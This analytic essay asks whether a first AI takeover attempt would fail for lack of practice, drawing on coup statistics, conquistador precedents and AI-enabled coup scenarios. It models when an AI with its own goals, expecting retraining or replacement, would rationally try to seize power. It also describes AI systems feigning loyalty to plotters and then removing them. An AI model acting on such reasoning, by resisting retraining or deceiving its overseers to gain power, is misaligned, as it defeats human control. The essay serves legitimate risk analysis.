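An AI takeover is a seizure of power by AI systems against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Some people argue that the first AI system to attempt one would be incompetent at it and would almost certainly fail, because competence at a long task requires feedback on that task, and no AI system has ever had feedback on taking power.

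One version of this argument, from a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay that makes a case against AI doom, is that an AI would be bad at taking over the planet because nobody would have built it for that purpose. The reply is that developers would still train it in the separate skills a takeover needs. An opponent answers that people also get training in all those skills, yet nobody specializes in every one, and that an AI would have to outdo nearly every other person and machine to gain control of the world.

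McCluskey's *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) separates tasks by how much feedback they offer. McCluskey expects early AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than any single person in most respects) to be better than the US government at manipulating public opinion, where it can learn from experience. Fighting a war should be harder for it, because that requires beliefs about cause and effect that are difficult to test in advance.

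Tom Davidson, who studies the political risks of AI at the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar distinction in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A political plan plays out over months in a complicated society, and history books show only indirectly which decisions worked. He was judging 2025 training methods, so his view of what AI systems lack may already be out of date.

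Coups are a useful test of the claim that competence needs feedback because plotters, like an AI trying to take power, can't practise the whole task. Scholars of coups have not applied their findings to this claim, so the inferences from coups to AI systems are this report's own unless credited to someone else.

### What the record weakens

About half of all recorded coup attempts succeed, even though most of the people who launch them have never launched one before. If people needed feedback on seizing power before they could do it, first-time plotters would nearly always fail. Plotters also don't seem to need an earlier attempt in their own country to learn from. On Marshall's list for sub-Saharan Africa, 17 of the 37 first recorded attempts in a country succeeded.

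The coup record is enough to reject the inference that an AI system cannot take power because it has never done so. It isn't enough to give an AI system even odds, partly because the plotters chose when to act and many other plots never became attempts. An AI system that could also choose its moment would have the same advantage, so the 50% figure is more relevant to whether an attempt would succeed once launched than to whether a given AI system could take power.

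Many successful plotters also started from strong positions. In Albrecht and colleagues' data, members of the political elite succeeded far more often than combat officers. An AI system with no office and no troops would resemble the combat officers more than the elite, but it would lack even a captain's soldiers, who are used to obeying him. The record contains hardly any attempts by plotters with no position, because the usual definition of a coup requires plotters to come from inside the state.

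The third limit, and the most important for the feedback argument, is that officers have never practised a coup but have had years of feedback on many of its parts through their ordinary work. The coup record therefore shows that people can combine familiar skills in an unfamiliar task, but not that anyone can succeed without those skills.

So a weaker form of the argument still holds, in which competence at a long task requires feedback on most of its parts. But the fact that no AI system has taken power before doesn't show that AI systems lack feedback on the parts, and they do get it on some. Developers train them heavily on programming, for example, and they learn a good deal about persuasion from the conversations in their training data. An experiment on Reddit surprised Davidson because, as he remembered it, AI-written arguments ranked close to the top 1% of human commenters for persuasiveness.

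Being good at most of the steps in seizing power may not be enough. Suppose there are five steps, and a plotter has a 90% chance of completing each step he has practised. If he has practised all five, he succeeds 59% of the time. If one step is new to him and he has only a 30% chance at it, his overall chance falls to 20%. For an AI system, the weak step might be predicting how frightened officials and soldiers will behave in a crisis. Human coup plotters find that hard too, although they have known some of those people for years.

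### Careers, rivalry and training

Plotters may also be better prepared than their lack of practice suggests, because promotion favors political ability. One successful coup is weak evidence of its leader's ability, but an officer's career includes many smaller contests. Suppose half of all young officers are politically able, and that able officers win 60% of their contests for promotion and influence while clumsy ones win 40%. Then 88% of officers who win five in a row are able. Armies could produce skilled plotters even if nobody learned anything, because the clumsy officers would drop out.

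Competing for promotion prepares officers to plot coups only if the skills that win promotions also win coups. The two probably draw on similar skills, since both involve judging who will support whom. However, rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over capable ones, which would weaken the effect or even reverse it. Elite plotters' high success rate doesn't show that rivalry prepared them, because they had better positions as well as more past victories. A better test would compare generals with similar commands in armies that promote through factional struggles and in armies that promote by seniority. If rivalry prepares plotters, the first group should succeed at coups more often.

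Training is the nearest equivalent for AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It can make far more attempts than an officer could in a career. But most of the tasks are ones that developers can score easily, whereas an officer competes against people who want him to lose and who change their behaviour when they notice what he is doing.

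Davidson can imagine developers closing this gap by extracting lessons about strategy from historical records, letting AI systems act in simple artificial environments, and later having them pursue goals in the real world and learn from the results. Developers could do this without having a takeover in mind, because companies have ordinary reasons to want AI systems that can negotiate, win contracts and outmanoeuvre competitors over several months. Those skills are close to the ones officers acquire as they rise through the ranks. AI systems' competence is therefore better judged by whether they receive feedback on long contests with people who resist them than by whether any has attempted a takeover.

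### How AI systems differ from officers

An AI system trained on much of the internet has had access to accounts of far more coups than any officer could study. This is probably a small advantage, because general knowledge of past coups seems to have given human plotters little help.

Running many copies could be a much larger advantage. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The copies could work around the clock. If they also had the same goals, they would avoid one of the greatest dangers in a human conspiracy, approaching someone who turns out to be loyal to the government.

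But copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy estimates the chance of success, that a typical error has size *σ*, and that the errors of any two copies have correlation *ρ*. The typical error in the average of *n* estimates is then

*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If the correlation *ρ* between the copies' errors is 0.8, averaging the estimates of a million copies reduces the error by only about 11%, compared with 99.9% if their errors were independent. A general who asks three colleagues with different careers might get a better second opinion than an AI system that consults a million copies of itself.

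An AI system's lack of formal authority is a more serious handicap. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect others to join, an AI system would struggle to win them over, because few would expect their colleagues to side with a machine. An AI system that openly bid for power would therefore have to win without the undecided officers, or act through people who already had authority.

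It would also depend on people for longer. McCluskey starts from the common objection that an AI could not conquer the world because it needs humans to supply electricity and computer chips. Coup leaders need cooperation too. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. But coup leaders take over a working state whose employees mostly keep going to work. An AI system that damaged the economy while winning might be unable to maintain its hardware, which McCluskey lists as one way its attempt could end. Cheap robots would reduce this dependence. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after mass production, though they would need to become much more capable to replace people at every task.

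The people defending against a first AI attempt would be beginners too, like many of the governments that faced Africa's first coups. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) warns that the human response to dangerous AI may be extremely incompetent. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. One of the paper's examples is a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training pushed the model towards the sexually explicit text it was meant to avoid. The staff were asleep and noticed only after the training run finished.

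That was an accident that no opponent was trying to exploit, so it is limited evidence of how people would handle a real attempt. People have also been discussing AI takeover for years before one has happened, and defenders can use AI too. Still, the feedback argument covers only one side's competence, and an incompetent attempt can succeed against an even less competent defence.

### A system that expects to be replaced

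Officers who expect a purge will launch a coup at worse odds than officers who feel safe. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that has goals of its own and expects its developers to retrain or replace it. In either case, acting is better than waiting for the plotter if the chance of success exceeds (*C* − *A*) / (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the gain from success, *C* is the loss from failure and *A* is the expected loss from waiting.

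Suppose that retraining would be exactly as bad for the system as a failed attempt, because either would erase its goals. If it expects retraining with probability *r*, then *A* is *rC* and the threshold becomes

(1 − *r*) *C* / (*B* + *C*).

With a failure three times as bad as a success is good, this gives:

| Chance of retraining if it waits | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
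| 33% | 50% |
| 67% | 25% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

An AI system that was certain to lose its goals anyway would have nothing to lose by trying to take power. Few officers are in that position, because those who lose their command usually survive. But developers often replace their models, which suggests that the first AI attempt could come early, from a system with poor odds of success.

Several assumptions behind the table may be wrong. The successor might want much the same things as the system, and if that reduced the system's loss from retraining from 3 to 0.5, the threshold would be 62.5% even with retraining certain. The system might also have better options than a takeover, such as bargaining with its developers or persuading people that its aims are worthwhile. The calculation applies only to a system that has lasting goals and wants to protect them, which is much less certain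 of AI systems than of colonels. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also argues that a system choosing rationally would need to see some realistic chance of success, so the zero in the last row is a limit rather than a forecast of when a system would act.

Overconfidence could lead to an early attempt even without the threat of retraining. McCluskey expects several leading AI systems to exist at once and to differ widely in how well they judge their own abilities. Before any of them can take over the world, one will probably mistakenly believe that it can. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of making this mistake, there would be a 65% chance that at least one made it. Rivalry also gives systems a reason to act early, because another with different goals may move first. McCluskey puts the chance of something like this happening above 10%.

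McCluskey argues that a very intelligent system may not judge its chances accurately, because people's ability to make well-calibrated predictions isn't closely related to their other abilities, and that AI systems should be well calibrated mainly about things they can easily test. Current systems sometimes misjudge their circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that Claude models that broke into outside companies' systems during tests tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

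The first AI attempt may well have worse odds than a typical coup, then, but mainly because an overconfident or desperate system is likely to act first, rather than because AIs lack practice. Lack of practice would make every unpractised system harmless, but if the least patient system acts first, its failure would be weak evidence about more capable systems that are still waiting. A failed attempt could also do enormous damage, and the outcomes McCluskey considers possible range from a useful alarm to the end of life on Earth.

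### Conquest as a precedent

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, compares an AI takeover to conquest rather than a coup. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three men who won control of large territories or trade routes with small forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and by 1521 had defeated the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops.

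These cases resemble an AI takeover more than coups do in one respect, because the conquerors were outsiders who held no office in the states they attacked. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes win with few resources, little initial knowledge of its opponents and only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning. If that is right, an AI would not need miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything to take power.

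The conquerors relied heavily on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of his allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could likewise begin as a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge. An AI system could get around its lack of authority this way, but only where society was already badly divided and one side trusted its AI advisers.

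Kokotajlo's account does, however, support the feedback argument about the value of experience. He thinks the conquerors were more cunning than their opponents because they had "experience with this sort of thing" and the locals did not. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts for more than a century. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. We can't use the conquests to test that suggestion, since nobody thinks the Spaniards won by being more intelligent than the Aztecs.

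Cortés also had a second chance, which failed coup plotters seldom get. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, but the people of Tenochtitlán rose against the Spaniards and drove them out, killing many of them. Cortés survived because the city of Tlaxcala sheltered him, and he returned with a much larger force. An AI system that lost its first battle and had nowhere to retreat would be as unlikely as a captured plotter to get another chance.

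The most common objection is that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killing its emperor and setting off a civil war over the succession. Matthew Barnett also pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. He attributed this to African immunity. Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos. He dropped this limit after reading three long histories, and in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

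Afonso's success shows that a small force could win without an epidemic. But he aimed to hold ports rather than rule whole empires, and disease played a large part in the two conquests most like a takeover, those of Cortés and Pizarro. Kokotajlo denies picking his examples for their success, noting that the two men defeated the two largest empires in the Americas. A fairer test would start with every expedition of a few hundred men that tried to conquer a state, including forgotten ones. The successes show that such conquests are possible, but estimating how likely they are requires counting the failures too.

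### When people use AI to seize power

In an AI-enabled coup, people rely on advanced AI to seize power, and they stay in charge afterwards if the plan succeeds. The feedback argument is a weak objection to this scenario because the people can supply the political experience, the formal authority and the judgment about when to act, and leave to AI the tasks it does best.

Every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that AI systems could replace these people, in which case a leader might no longer need human supporters. The danger of a coup is greatest if the systems are loyal to a single person, openly or secretly, or if only a few people have access to the most powerful ones. Forethought is mainly concerned about coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and it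 thinks a coup using AI could happen even in an established democracy.

This would change the coordination problem that Singh's theory is based on. In the earlier example, a coup needs six of ten army units. If six of those units are machines that obey one person, that person wins whatever the human commanders expect. Officers' fear of civil war and reluctance to fire on fellow citizens would no longer protect the government.

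Even partial automation could matter. In the earlier global-game example, a coup could succeed only if it needed no more than a quarter of the army, so one that needed 40% failed. If machines loyal to the plotters provide 20% of the army's strength, the plotters need only another 20 percentage points from the soldiers who provide the other 80%, or a quarter of those soldiers. That just meets the limit, so the coup could now succeed even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

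Davidson, who finds Singh's theory fairly convincing, told Filan that far less might be enough. If 10% of military AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could win unopposed. The passive systems would be like officers who stay in barracks, but with no risk that they intervene later.

The same logic can protect a government. If five of the ten units are machines that will defend the constitution no matter who seems to be winning, a coup can never reach six. Plotters could not demoralise those units by announcing a victory on the radio. Automation therefore makes expectations on the day of the coup matter less, and an earlier decision about whose orders the machines follow matter much more. For this reason, Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments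 buy such systems from several independent suppliers.

Forethought also points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, but those cases don't show how often small forces win. Combat officers, who usually have some troops and not much else, failed in 71% of their attempts. The coup record is even less useful for judging whether a president could take power by gradually placing loyal AI systems throughout the government, which Davidson considers one of the more plausible routes. That would be a self-coup, and most of the lists behind the 50% figure leave self-coups out.

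One of Filan's doubts is that other people could use AI to stop the plotters. Davidson agrees that this would help where access is widely shared, but a head of state might have the legal authority to decide which software runs on the army's machines, and opponents could not simply install their own. Access to the strongest systems is already sometimes restricted. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to its own staff and selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners could repair their systems before others had similar tools, but one company chose which partners got access.

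Filan also suggests that the head of an AI company might hold back for fear that the AI has goals of its own. Suppose the company head thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI takes power from him after a successful coup. If he considers this as bad as a failed coup, with the same stakes as before, the chance of success he needs before launching rises only from 75% to 79%. If he considers it ten times as bad, he should not launch however likely the coup is to succeed. The fear of losing control would deter people who think an AI takeover would be a catastrophe, but not people who think it would be no worse than a failed coup. Davidson accepts that such worries could make companies hesitate, though he expects many to deploy their systems widely anyway.

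Davidson expects future armies to use hundreds of different AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, and he thinks one company might find it too difficult to gain control of them all. Contractors would review the designs, and armies already guard against foreign tampering.

An AI-enabled coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Forethought warns that people might stage a coup with AI systems that are only pretending to share their aims. If the coup succeeded, the systems could then remove the people who launched it, much as Nasser removed Naguib. An AI system in that position would already have authority, so its first attempt to take power for itself would resemble the insider coups that succeed about three times in four.

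### One chance for each side

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to superintelligence development, apply the idea of a first attempt to the defenders. They argue that humanity has one chance to get superintelligence right, because a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929 to stop a German invasion. France had studied the First World War carefully and judged that an army would need at least three days to get through the Ardennes, which would leave time to respond. In 1940 the Germans came through quickly, and France fell.

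Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI systems. But any test people can safely survive differs from the real situation, which they can't count on surviving. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion. Governments have the same problem judging their officers' loyalty.

Having only one try affects the attacker too. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes that attack and defence in a war are both one-shot, and one side often succeeds. Germany had never tried its plan against France before 1940 either. If having only one try made failure likely for everyone, plotters and governments would both usually lose, which is impossible when one side's defeat is the other's victory. The result of an AI attempt would therefore depend on which side was less badly prepared, and can't be predicted from the feedback argument or from the defenders'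 single chance.

Yudkowsky's pessimism also rests on other arguments, mainly that a superintelligence would be much better than people at planning and at handling new situations. The coup record can't be used to test this, because both sides in a coup are human. Lawfare's review of the book says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, among other questions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

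A failed attempt may be the end for one AI system, but others can follow, so the defenders still have to win every time. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeded would be 67%. If the defenders learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chances, the figure would fall to 34%. This assumes that the attackers don't improve between attempts, which is optimistic if later systems are more capable.

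People disagree about how much the defenders would learn. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay quote several researchers who expect people to learn from failures short of catastrophe. One of them, Joe Carlsmith, thinks people might catch AI systems attempting to take over. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* expresses doubt that there is a single threshold after which everything is lost, because experience with AI so far doesn't suggest one.

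Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a failed attempt would almost certainly come from a much weaker system than the one people should fear, so people might draw the wrong lesson from it. The page also contrasts AI companies with NASA, whose engineers identified and corrected the probable causes of the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

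Rulers who survive coup attempts have often managed with less understanding than NASA's engineers had. Gaddafi, for example, could rearrange his regime after each attempt without knowing what the plotters had been thinking. After a failed AI attempt, developers and governments could similarly limit what any AI system can control, even if they couldn't explain why this one had acted as it did. Like dividing an army, this would have a drawback, because a company or country that restricts its AI systems makes them less useful, while its rivals may not restrict theirs.
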